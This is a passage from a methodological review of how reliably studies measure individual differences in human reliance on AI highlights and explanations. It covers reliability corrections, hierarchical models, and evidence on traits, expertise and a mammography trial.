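In *Rethinking the Reliability Paradox*, a 2025 conference talk, Haaf names the two usual remedies as running more trials or measuring accuracy instead of response times. Both assume that people's performance is too noisy to show their real abilities. But *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* suggests that people may differ less in many such tasks than researchers have thought, and more trials cannot create differences that do not exist. For misplaced highlights, this is less of a worry than noise because the real standard deviation is 25 points.

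### How unreliable scores hide a link with a trait

Many studies want to know whether a trait predicts how people use highlights. Chance weakens any such correlation, and a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in the early twentieth century shows by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose a trait's true correlation with highlight harm is 0.40, and the reliability is 0.80 for the questionnaire and 0.66 for the harm score. The expected correlation in the study is then 0.29. Researchers would need about 90 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with 47 if both scores were perfectly reliable. If the harm score had a reliability of only 0.40, they would need about 150. With 30 participants, they would detect the correlation of 0.29 only about one time in three. When they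 did detect it, they would overestimate it, because a correlation has to reach 0.36 to be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation. Hedge and colleagues did this for two scores from the flanker task, the slowdown and the increase in errors, and the correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.50. The corrected value is only an estimate, and it becomes very unstable when the reliabilities are low. Some weak correlations also remain weak or disappear after chance is taken into account. *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* allowed for chance in the same data and found evidence that flanker scores are unrelated to scores on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in when the word may spell a different colour. Many researchers had assumed that both tasks measure the ability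 to suppress a response.

Luck can also create a correlation between baseline errors and harm. Someone who is unlucky in the verdict-only trials gets a high baseline error rate and, because harm is calculated by subtracting that rate, a low measured harm. Highlights will then seem to do less harm to people who are bad at finding faults. If the two true error rates in the second chocolate experiment correlate at 0.5, this artefact alone contributes a correlation of about −0.25. Using different trials to measure skill and to calculate harm avoids the problem, for example the 70 correct detections for skill and the other 15 for harm.

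### Giving each person their own highlight effect

Instead of calculating a score for each person and analysing the scores afterwards, researchers can fit one statistical model to all the trials. For highlights it could look like this:

log-odds of an error = aᵢ + bᵢ × highlight + dⱼ

Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The term aᵢ is person i's general tendency to make errors, dⱼ is the difficulty of image j, and "highlight" is 1 if the trial has a misplaced highlight and 0 otherwise. The term bᵢ is the change that the highlight makes for that person. Statisticians call aᵢ a random intercept and bᵢ a random slope. The model estimates the average of the slopes and their standard deviation, which measures how much people differ in their response to the highlight. Because the model includes the difficulty of each image, it does not have to treat all trials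 as interchangeable.

A model with only random intercepts allows for differences in skill but assumes that highlights change everyone's log-odds by the same amount. It can estimate the average effect well, but not how the effect differs between people. In their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues fitted only random intercepts, explaining that the conditions of interest did not vary within a person. That was the right choice, since estimating random slopes requires data from the same person both with and without explanations.

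These models also pull extreme estimates towards the mean, which is called shrinkage. In simple cases, a person's estimate is the group mean plus the reliability times the person's distance from that mean. With a reliability of 0.66 and the average harm of 25 points, an inspector with a measured harm of 60 points gets an estimate of 48. Another, who seems to have done 10 points better with misplaced highlights, gets an estimate of about 2 points of harm. Extreme scores are more likely to owe a lot to luck, so the adjusted values are closer to the truth on average. But the adjustment depends on the group. If one experienced inspector takes part in a study of students, the model will pull that inspector's estimate towards the students' mean, which may make it less accurate.

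*A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* applies such a model to Hedge and colleagues' Stroop data. With a small part of the data, about as many trials as studies of individual differences typically use, the ordinary correlation between the two sessions was 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to 0.36. With all 1,440 trials per person it was 0.55, so the first estimate was wrong and its interval misleadingly narrow. The model's estimates were 0.31 with the small data set and 0.72 with the full one. The model did not make up for the missing trials, but its interval for the small data set, from −0.32 to 0.82, was wide enough to show that the data could not support a firm conclusion.

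Researchers who want to relate highlight effects to a trait should include the trait in the model. If they instead correlate the adjusted estimates with questionnaire scores, they treat uncertain values as exact.

The same approach works with more detailed models of how people decide. *A race to belief* (2025) applies a hierarchical drift-diffusion model to students who chose between AI and human informants. Such a model assumes that a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, then decides. In inspection, this could help distinguish inspectors who stop early because they need little evidence from those who gather evidence quickly.

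### Distinct groups or a continuum

Random slopes usually come with the assumption that people's effects follow a bell curve. There may instead be two kinds of inspector, and a mean and standard deviation cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The figures for misplaced highlights would be the same if half the participants missed 29 per cent of faults and the other half missed 79 per cent. The average error rate with the verdict alone also happens to be 29 per cent, so the summary figures are consistent with misplaced highlights having no effect on half the participants and making the rest much less accurate.

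The shape of the distribution can help, but 30 people are too few to show it clearly. Under the two-group explanation, about three of the 30 would miss seven, eight or nine of their 15 faults. If error rates varied continuously with the same mean and spread, about seven would, so a sample with five would fit either explanation reasonably well. Müller and colleagues have a better argument for a continuum: the gaze data also varied gradually.

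Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, recruited 200 participants online, enough to show the shape of the results. Participants looked at wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. They needed a heatmap to find that stretch, because similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance. For one group, the heatmap marked exactly the right stretch. For the others, it was shifted sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the right stretch. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

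The table shows their accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The last two columns come from the formula for V and are not in the paper.

| Heatmap on the right stretch | Mean accuracy | Observed standard deviation | Real standard deviation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 21.9 points | 0.85 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 14.6 points | 0.67 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 7.1 points | 0.29 |
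| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 5.8 points | 0.21 |

With fully correct heatmaps, the scores formed two clusters, one near chance and one well above it, and 23 of 51 people got at least 80 per cent right. With heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Poorer heatmaps lowered the share of people who learned the pattern, while the rest stayed near chance throughout. Few people therefore scored near the average of 69 per cent, and the lower means with poorer heatmaps do not reflect a small decline in everyone's score.

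Reliability fell from 0.85 to 0.21 although the test and the number of trials stayed the same. When almost everyone is guessing, there is little real difference to measure, and the spread at 55 per cent is no larger than luck alone could produce. Reliability therefore depends on the conditions as well as the test, so a researcher cannot just adopt a value from another study.

Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) only when the heatmaps were fully correct. At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, the accuracy scores were less reliable, which alone would have made such correlations about 40 to 50 per cent weaker than with fully correct heatmaps, so the weak correlations there are not surprising. Lower reliability cannot explain why most correlations were also near zero at 85 per cent, where the accuracy scores were still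 fairly reliable.

The study's task differed from inspection because participants predicted what an AI would say instead of judging a product. Each participant also saw only one quality of heatmap, so nobody knows who would have succeeded with a better one. Even the successful participants differed from each other, as only 12 of the 23 with high scores could describe the pattern correctly afterwards.

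To test whether people fall into distinct groups, researchers can fit a model with two or more types of people and a model in which people vary continuously, then compare how well each predicts trials that were not used to fit it. Comparing a two-type model only with one in which everyone is the same is not enough, because the two-type model will usually perform better if people differ at all, even if the differences are gradual. It also helps to check whether the same people end up in the same group when the analysis uses gaze instead of errors, or data from another day. Splitting a sample at the median can't show whether groups exist, because it produces two equal groups from any data.

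### Models that infer a hidden reliance strategy

*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of how readily people switch to the AI's answer that works even when they never give a first answer of their own. In the study, 60 online participants sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories such as "dog" and "car". In each block, they had AI advice for 48 pictures and none for the other 16.

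The trials without advice show how skilled each person is and how difficult each picture is. From these, the model calculates θ, the probability that this person would have classified this picture correctly alone. It assumes that people keep their answer if the AI agrees and switch to the AI's answer with probability α if it disagrees. When the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is therefore θ + (1 − θ)α. Someone who gets 60 per cent of such pictures right alone and 90 per cent with correct advice has an α of 0.75, because switching corrected three quarters of their errors. The model estimates α for each person at different levels of their own confidence and the AI's, and shrinks these estimates as described above.

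The inferred strategies closely resembled those the researchers observed directly in 75 other participants, who did the task in two steps. People followed the AI more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when it was more accurate. Most used the AI's advice very effectively, but a small subset did not. Using advice well was easier in this task than it would be in inspection, because everyone can recognise a dog and participants learned the right answer after every trial.

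Later models allow for more kinds of difference. Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, describe decisions as a mixture of several types. In each type, the person combines their own confidence with the AI's in a particular way, weighs the expected gain from accepting the advice against a perceived penalty for being wrong, and responds more or less sharply to the difference. Their model predicted decisions better than the methods they compared it with, and most decision-makers appeared to see a high penalty for errors. However, the model assigns a type to each decision rather than to each person, so the same person can change type from case to case, and the result does not show that inspectors fall into fixed groups. Li et al., in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model how different forms of AI assistance change the weight people give to each piece of information, and report that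 the change differs with cognitive style.

Tejeda and colleagues' model would need an important change to describe highlights, because it assumes that people form their own judgement as well as they would alone and that correct advice can only help. In the second chocolate experiment, participants shown only the AI's verdict found 57 per cent of faults even when that verdict was wrongly "intact". Those given a correct verdict and a misplaced highlight found only 46 per cent, which no value of α can produce. The highlight had reduced the search itself, which changed θ. A model for inspectors therefore also needs each person's probability of continuing to search after finding no fault in the highlighted area. Gaze data would help to estimate this separately from the person's willingness to accept the verdict.

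## Whether traits predict who relies on explanations

In the second chocolate experiment, people differed in how many faults they missed when the highlight was misplaced, by more than luck alone could explain. If a lasting trait caused these differences, a questionnaire could be used to predict who is likely to stop searching at an empty highlight. Researchers have tested need for cognition, trust in machines, complacency, personality and a gene as predictors. The results are hard to compare, partly because the researchers were often answering different questions.

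### Reliance, attention and the effect of an explanation

A study can ask whether a trait predicts:

- how often people follow the AI, with or without explanations
- how much attention they pay to explanations
- how much adding an explanation changes their behaviour

A trait can explain why highlights shorten one inspector's search and not another's only if it is linked to the change in behaviour. The table gives invented numbers for two traits.

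| | Faults missed, verdict alone | Faults missed, misplaced highlight | Highlight harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A, low scorers | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Trait A, high scorers | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Trait B, low scorers | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Trait B, high scorers | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

If a study showed highlights to everyone, the two traits would look the same, with low scorers missing 60 per cent of faults and high scorers 40 per cent. A verdict-only condition distinguishes them by showing how people perform without highlights. People who score high on trait A find more faults with or without highlights, and highlights harm everyone's performance equally. Trait B makes no difference in the verdict-only condition, but highlights harm high scorers less than low scorers.

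Measuring attention to the explanation does not solve this problem. Two inspectors may both study a heatmap for two seconds, and then one searches the rest of the board while the other passes it.

In the statistical model from the previous section, bᵢ is the change that a misplaced highlight makes to person i's log-odds of an error. To test a trait, researchers can split this change into parts:

bᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × traitᵢ + uᵢ

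If the trait scores are centred on zero, β₀ is the effect of the highlight on someone with an average score. β₁ is the change in that effect for each additional point on the trait, and uᵢ is the part of person i's effect that the trait does not explain. Statisticians call β₁ an interaction between trait and highlight. Estimating it requires data both with and without highlights, though the two sets of data can come from different people if the researchers assign highlights at random.

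Even a real interaction may be of little practical use. Suppose that highlight harm has a real standard deviation of 22 points, one of the estimates for the chocolate experiment, and that its true correlation with a trait is −0.3. Someone one standard deviation above average on the trait would suffer about 7 points less harm than average. But harm would still have a standard deviation of 21 points among people with the same trait score, so the questionnaire would be little help in predicting the harm to any one inspector.

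### Need for cognition

To measure need for cognition, researchers ask people to rate how well statements about effortful thinking describe them. A common short questionnaire has six statements, rated from "extremely uncharacteristic of me" to "extremely characteristic of me". People who enjoy thinking may find it less of a burden to keep searching after an empty highlight, but they may also take more interest in the explanation, which gives it more chance to mislead them.

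Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people recruited online to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by choosing an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, suggested both and gave figures on carbohydrates and flavour as an explanation. Simple displays showed only this advice. Others used "cognitive forcing", which pushed people to think for themselves, for instance by making them wait for the suggestion. The 199 people included in the analysis answered four questions about need for cognition, and the researchers split them into high and low scorers at the median.

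The table shows how often people followed the AI's choice of ingredient to replace. The figures for correct suggestions are not in the paper but are approximations calculated from its averages.

| | Followed right suggestions | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, simple display | 85% | 77% |
| High scorers, cognitive forcing | 81% | 57% |
| Low scorers, simple display | 57% | 50% |
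| Low scorers, cognitive forcing | 50% | 37% |

With the simple displays, high scorers followed wrong suggestions much more often than low scorers did. This is not evidence that low scorers were better at spotting the AI's errors, because both groups chose the right ingredient in fewer than one in ten cases when the AI was wrong. In those cases, low scorers more often made a different mistake from the AI's (38 against 16 per cent). They also followed fewer of the right suggestions. They may have found the task harder or taken less care over it, and counting only agreement with wrong advice would have made this look like healthy scepticism.

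Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing mainly helped high scorers. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of decisions with both the right ingredient and the best substitute from 2 to 11 per cent among high scorers. The rise among low scorers, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not statistically significant. But a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The gains differed by 6 points, with a standard error of about 4 points inferred from the published test results, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For the choice of ingredient alone, forcing helped both groups significantly, by 21 and 17 points.

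Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no clear advantage for high scorers. Their 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications, with different groups given no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. High and low scorers who saw explanations did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47). Using exact scores instead of the high/low split did not change this. The standard error for accuracy makes a gap of more than about 6 percentage points unlikely.

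Groups can rely on the AI to different degrees and still be about equally accurate. The AI was right about five of the eight loan applications. If high scorers had followed it 10 percentage points more often in every case, their accuracy would have risen by 10 points on those five and fallen by 10 points on the other three, an average gain of only 2.5 points. The loan result therefore conflicts less with the nutrition study than it seems.

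Cau and Spano also asked participants which information had mattered most to their decisions. Low and high scorers both ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the information about the AI's prediction last. Cau and Spano had expected low scorers to rank the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy above the explanation. The trait therefore did not predict how important people said the explanations were, though these rankings do not measure how long people looked at the explanations.

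Neither study tested whether the trait changes the effect of adding an explanation. The AI in the nutrition study always gave an explanation, so the study compared ways of delivering one. The main test in the loan study compared high and low scorers who all had explanations. The loan study's design would also allow a test of whether the trait changes the effect of adding an explanation, because one group saw the AI's prediction without one.

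According to Cau and Spano, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence in their maze experiments that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on over-reliance when the mazes were hard. These mazes may have been so difficult that even people who enjoy thinking relied on the AI.

Two studies of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues, which Cau and Spano also describe, had different results. In the 2019 study, where users had to open the explanations themselves, explanations made people who scored low on the trait more confident in their playlists and high scorers less confident. In the 2020 study, where explanations were always visible, the trait had no effect on how people perceived them. Highlights in inspection usually appear without a click, so the 2020 study is the closer comparison.

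### A possible reversal between high and low scorers

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) gives the clearest sign that need for cognition changes the effect of an explanation. It reanalysed part of the loan data together with data from a similar study of job applications, comparing local explanations, which show how each feature of a case contributed to the prediction, with summaries of how the model works in general. The over-reliance analysis covered cases in which the AI was wrong and reported low confidence. Among people with low need for cognition, local explanations reduced the share who copied the wrong prediction from about 28 to 11 per cent. Among those with high need for cognition, local explanations raised it from 17 to about 24 per cent.

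If this is right, explanations of single cases, such as highlights, can protect people who dislike effortful thinking but mislead people who enjoy it. High scorers may work through the explanation, find it convincing and accept a conclusion they would otherwise have questioned. The nutrition study, in which high scorers followed more wrong suggestions, fits this idea.

The evidence is weak, however. The interaction was only just significant (p = 0.041) and rests on 133 decisions from a pool of 242 people. The estimated effect of local explanations on the odds of copying was about five times as large for high scorers as for low scorers, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.1 to 25 times. Cau and Spano required a p-value below 0.01 in their main analysis of the loan data, which this result would not have met. Each participant in the loan study also saw just one application in the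 main session where the AI was both wrong and unsure, so the result partly depends on how people reacted to that case.

The percentages in the text probably describe the loan task. The paper's coefficients use the hiring task as their baseline and imply much more copying there, with the rate falling from 81 to 62 per cent among low scorers and rising from 67 to 80 per cent among high scorers. The model constrains the effect to have the same direction in both tasks.

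### Need for cognition and good advice

People who score high on need for cognition may be better at using good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), 50 students solved 14 programming problems with a chatbot that gave misleading recommendations for six of them. Need for cognition correlated at 0.37 with appropriate reliance, the share of all recommendations that a student rightly followed or rejected. High scorers also rejected fewer helpful recommendations (−0.31), but the trait had no significant correlation with following misleading ones.

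Each student got only six misleading recommendations, so the over-reliance scores were probably too imprecise to reveal a modest link. Unlike the usual questionnaire, this one had five items about programming, such as whether students explored different solutions or tried to solve a problem before asking for help. High scorers may therefore have been keener or more experienced programmers, and programming knowledge had almost the same correlation with appropriate reliance as the questionnaire scores did.

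Resisting the AI is not always good either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI or human advisor who tried to persuade them. Participants who scored high on need for cognition were best able to resist. But the advisors argued for right answers as well as wrong ones, so resistance alone does not show that participants could tell the two apart. The experiments also tested advice in conversation, where the advisor can respond to objections, unlike a box on an image.

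### Trust in machines and complacency

People who tend to trust machines might check them less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a six-item questionnaire on this tendency, with statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". The questionnaire measures a general disposition, whereas trust in a particular AI can change during a session.

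Pitts and colleagues measured the students' general trust in AI for programming before the task, and it did not significantly predict whether they followed the chatbot's bad advice or rejected its good advice. Trust in the chatbot itself, which students rated afterwards, correlated at 0.44 with following bad advice. Trust may have led students to accept the errors, or students who missed the errors may have seen no reason to distrust the chatbot. Either way, an employer could not have used the later rating to predict who would rely on the chatbot too much.

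Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should. In 1993, Singh and colleagues published a questionnaire on people's potential for it. They reduced 100 candidate statements to 16 and analysed the answers of 139 people. One statement is that the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues argue that such statements mainly measure trust in particular devices, some now out of use, rather than willingness to monitor them.

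They tested their replacement, which has ten statements, on 475 people online. The answers formed two scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring scale was significantly related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations, with a correlation of magnitude 0.42. Adding it to the older questionnaire and the general tendency to trust machines also improved the prediction.

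This result does not yet show that the scale predicts behaviour, because people who say that monitoring matters are likely to say that they would monitor, whatever they do at work. Merritt and colleagues suggest eye tracking as a stronger test.

Inspectors who stop at a highlight may also not be complacent in this sense. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as shifting attention from an automated task to other work. In research they cite, more reliable automation made people more complacent when they had several tasks, but not when they had only one. Participants in the chocolate factory had nothing else to do and still searched less with highlights. A complacency questionnaire may therefore be more useful for a worker who runs a machine while checking its products than for someone who only inspects images.

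Another trait in the same study, "all-or-none" thinking about automation, may be more relevant to misplaced highlights. People with this trait tend to believe that a system must be broken if it makes an error. In earlier research, this belief predicted how far people's trust fell after an error. An inspector who thinks this way might see no defect in the highlighted area and reject a correct verdict. To test this, researchers would have to examine how the trait relates to errors on misplaced highlights, separately from errors on false alarms.

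### Working memory and a gene

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. In one test, people see up to three dots and then judge whether a new dot is in the same place as one of them. Inspectors need working memory to keep track of which areas of an image they have already searched and what a defect-free part looks like. Those who find this hard may be more tempted to let the AI decide.

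Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used genetics to study this idea. The gene they studied helps control the balance of dopamine and norepinephrine in the front of the brain. These two chemical messengers affect working memory, and earlier work had linked one variant of the gene to performance on the dot test. From 795 people whose genes they had analysed, they selected 50 with the combination of variants that should make the gene's enzyme least active, and 50 with the combination that should make it most active.

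Participants had ten seconds to match the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated military map with a friendly unit that could engage it. In the main part of the experiment, an automated aid recommended a pairing and was right in 160 of 200 trials. Participants could click a button to see the distances behind its recommendation. When the aid was right, the two groups were equally accurate. When the aid was wrong, the low-activity group was faster and more accurate, and checked recommendations more often. Over all 200 trials, the low-activity group was right 89.9 per cent of the time and the other group 87.6 per cent. Because the groups did equally well when the aid was right, the gap must have been about 11 points on the 40 trials with wrong advice.

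The group difference accounted for 12 per cent of the variance in accuracy on those trials. This figure overstates how well the gene would predict behaviour in an ordinary workforce, because comparing only the two extremes makes a link look stronger. The sample was also small for genetic research. Many early links between a single gene and behaviour came from samples of this size and disappeared in larger ones, so the result needs independent replication in people not selected for their genes.

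Parasuraman and colleagues did not test these participants' working memory, so even a successful replication would not show that the gene acted through working memory. They also did not compare the aid with and without explanations. The study therefore covers reliance and checking, but gives no direct evidence on whether working memory changes the effect of a highlight.

### Personality and beliefs about AI

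The broadest test of personal characteristics used highlights, though in text. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check whether an AI had correctly labelled online comments as toxic. The display coloured the ten words in each comment that had most influenced the AI and showed their weights in a bar chart. Participants had 20 minutes to review as many of the 100 comments as they could. The researchers recorded age, gender and experience with AI, and measured five broad personality traits with a ten-item questionnaire.

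None of these characteristics predicted how engaged participants were in finding comments that the AI had misclassified. Nor did they reliably predict trust or participants' own ratings of how well they understood the system. Only age and openness, a trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, predicted scores on a 15-point test of understanding. Scores fell by about half a point for every ten years of age. They also fell by about half a point for each point on the seven-point openness scale, although one might expect curious people to score higher.

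The link with age is more convincing than the link with openness. The researchers tested eight characteristics against four outcomes, so one or two of the 32 combinations could be expected to be significant by chance, and the result for openness was not strong (p = 0.026). The questionnaire also had only two items for each trait and measures openness less reliably than the other traits. Together, age and the five personality traits explained about 11 per cent of the differences in understanding.

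Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be more alike than different and question the value of tailoring explanations to fine-grained personal characteristics. Their results support this for understanding and engagement, at least for medium or large effects. But all participants saw the coloured words, so the study could not show whether the words changed some people's behaviour more than others'. A trait could be unrelated to engagement on average and still influence how a person responds to highlights. Participants also varied little in their experience with AI, which made any effect of it harder to detect.

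Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, came closer to testing such a response. Their participants guessed geographical locations with the help of an AI. Openness and experience influenced which form of explanation helped people and AI do better together than either could alone. This suggests that openness can influence the effect of an explanation, even if it has little to do with engagement. However, the study compared forms of explanation with each other, so it does not show whether openness changes what happens when a highlight is added to a plain verdict.

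People's beliefs about AI, which experience can change, may predict their behaviour better than stable traits do. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and let them request advice from a chatbot. People requested it for 81 per cent of the events. They asked more often if they thought the AI was helpful for the task, and less often if they thought they were good at planning events. How closely their plans then resembled the advice was largely unrelated to their general attitudes, age, gender, education or employment. More frequent users of such systems stayed slightly closer to the advice, with a correlation of 0.16.

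The decision to consult an AI may therefore have different causes from the decision to accept what it says. In many inspection systems, inspectors make only the second decision, because the highlight appears automatically. However, the attitude questions came at the end of the session, so the task may have influenced the answers. Most participants also requested advice for every event, so there was little variation in requests to explain.

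Confidence about the specific task did predict reliance. Before each event, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in planning it themselves and in the AI's information about it. Those with more confidence in themselves kept less of the advice, and those with more confidence in the AI kept more. An inspector could likewise rely on highlights for hairline cracks, which are hard to see, and ignore them for missing components, a difference that a questionnaire giving each person one score cannot show.

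## Whether expertise predicts who relies on explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether expert inspectors are less likely than beginners to be misled by a misplaced highlight, partly because researchers use "expertise" to mean four different things. An inspector can have any one of them without the others.

| Meaning of expertise | Usual measure | Why it might protect against a misplaced highlight | Why it might not |
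|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Errors on images without AI | A search is more likely to find the fault | Skill is no use to someone who stops searching |
| Experience | Years in the job, or professional grade | A practised search routine may survive the highlight | Long practice with one AI can create false expectations of another |
| Own estimate of skill | Self-rating | People who trust their own eyes defer less | They may also reject a correct verdict |
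| Knowledge of AI | Training or occupation | The person knows that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight | It does not make the fault easier to see |

Skill is the hardest of these to study because it changes how highlights affect error rates even when it does not change reliance. Suppose two inspectors respond to misplaced highlights in the same way, stopping there half the time and searching the rest of the image the other half. When they search, one finds 80 per cent of faults and the other finds 40 per cent. Misplaced highlights halve these figures to 40 and 20 per cent, so the skilled inspector loses 40 percentage points and the other loses 20. If correct highlights let both find every fault, the skilled inspector gains 20 points and the other gains 60. The skilled inspector therefore seems to benefit less from highlights and be harmed more by them, although both inspectors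 rely on them equally.

If a study finds that aids help weak performers most, the reason may be only that weak performers have more errors to correct. That finding is useful to an employer, but it does not show who relies on the highlight.

### A mammography trial with almost no average effect

The most detailed evidence on skill comes from a British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) in breast screening (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*). Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers trained to read the films and five breast clinicians read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. Each person read every case twice, once with prompts from the software and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. The prompts were marks on a paper copy of the films. One aim was to find out whether less qualified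 readers with the software could replace a radiologist as the second reader.

The software's prompts highlighted suspicious areas but did not classify the case as a whole. In an earlier evaluation, it had placed about two prompts on each case, so a prompt was only weak evidence of cancer. The trial compared having prompts with having no AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the highlights from the effect of having an AI.

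Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled for further tests) or in specificity (the share of healthy patients they did not recall). They also found no evidence that prompts affected able and less able readers differently.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. They gave each reader an ability score:

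ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The score is 1 for someone who recalls every cancer and no healthy patient, and 0 for someone who recalls both at the same rate. Without prompts, the readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They then modelled the chance of recall with and without prompts as a function of the reader's ability and the cancer's difficulty, and took the difference between the two as the effect of the software.

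According to the model, prompts seemed to help most readers and hinder the best ones. To check this against the raw data, the researchers divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. The table shows the recall rates without prompts and how often the software had marked the cancer.

| | 44 weaker readers | 6 stronger readers | Cancers correctly prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
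| 45 easier cancers | 89.8% | 92.2% | 82% |
| 15 harder cancers | 29.3% | 40.4% | 27% |

With prompts, the weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The stronger readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7), which left them slightly below the weaker readers' unaided rate. Povyakalo and colleagues concluded that the trial's average effect was close to zero because real gains and losses cancelled each other out.

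The last column of the table suggests a mechanism. The software mostly missed the same cancers as people did, so it gave little help where readers needed it most. A strong reader who noticed a faint sign in an unmarked area could have dismissed it because there was no prompt, but this could not have happened to a weak reader who had not seen the sign.

But the evidence for harm to strong readers is much weaker than the confidence interval suggests. It comes from 89 decisions by six people, so a fall of 14.5 points is about 13 decisions. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the dividing lines after looking at the estimated effects, because those lines separated readers who gained from readers who lost. The confidence interval does not account for that choice.

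False reassurance from a missing prompt also cannot explain the largest harm in the model, which was for cancers that the software had marked correctly. For the reader with the highest ability score, the estimated chance of recalling such a cancer of medium difficulty fell from 71 to 28 per cent. When the researchers analysed correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers separately in the raw data, they found no significant effect in either group.

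### Regression to the mean

Luck in the unaided session could produce much the same pattern. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, because luck usually helped make the first score extreme. This tendency, called regression to the mean, can make an aid that has no effect seem to help weak performers and hinder strong ones.

Imagine 100 equally skilled inspectors who each miss 30 per cent of faults on average, with or without highlights. Each inspects 20 faulty boards without highlights and 20 equally difficult ones with them. A researcher ranks them by their results without highlights and compares the two halves.

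| | Missed without highlights | Missed with highlights | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse half of the ranking | 38% | 30% | 8 points better |
| Better half of the ranking | 22% | 30% | 8 points worse |

The two halves differ only in luck, which does not carry over to the second set of boards. If the researcher had ranked the inspectors by a separate test, both halves would have missed about 30 per cent in both conditions.

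Real inspectors differ in skill, so only part of an extreme score is luck. If nothing changes between two equally difficult tests, an inspector's expected second score is the mean plus the reliability times the difference between the first score and the mean, the same formula as in shrinkage.

In the second chocolate experiment, baseline error rates for misplaced highlights averaged 29 per cent, with a reliability of 0.63. Someone who missed 49 per cent would therefore be expected to miss about 42 per cent in an identical second block. If a study added a useless aid to the second block, this person would appear to gain about 7 points from it.

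The mammography reanalysis has this weakness because the unaided session supplied both the ability scores and the baseline for measuring the effect of prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues dismissed the problem because readers' ability scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). That argument is not convincing, because a reader who catches three extra cancers by chance gets a higher ability score whether or not sensitivity and ability correlate across the whole group.

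By a rough calculation, luck could have raised the six strongest readers' unaided detection of hard cancers by up to about 8 points, which would account for roughly half of the 14.5-point fall. The calculation uses the spread of ability scores in the paper's histogram and treats each decision as an independent random event. The true figure is probably lower, since readers tend to react the same way when they see the same image twice. Choosing the hard cancers by how many people missed them has an opposite effect of only about 2 points, because each cancer had 50 readers. There may still be some harm to strong readers after accounting for luck, but the data cannot establish it.

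Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring skill on a separate set of cases. The trial's mammograms came in three sets of 60, so a new analysis could classify readers by their unaided results on one set and measure the effect of prompts on the other two, then repeat this with a different set used to classify them. A factory could classify inspectors by their results from the previous month.

Another solution is to calculate skill from both conditions together, so that luck in either one raises the skill score equally. If U is a person's score without highlights and A is the score with them, then

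covariance of (A − U) and (A + U) = variance of A − variance of U

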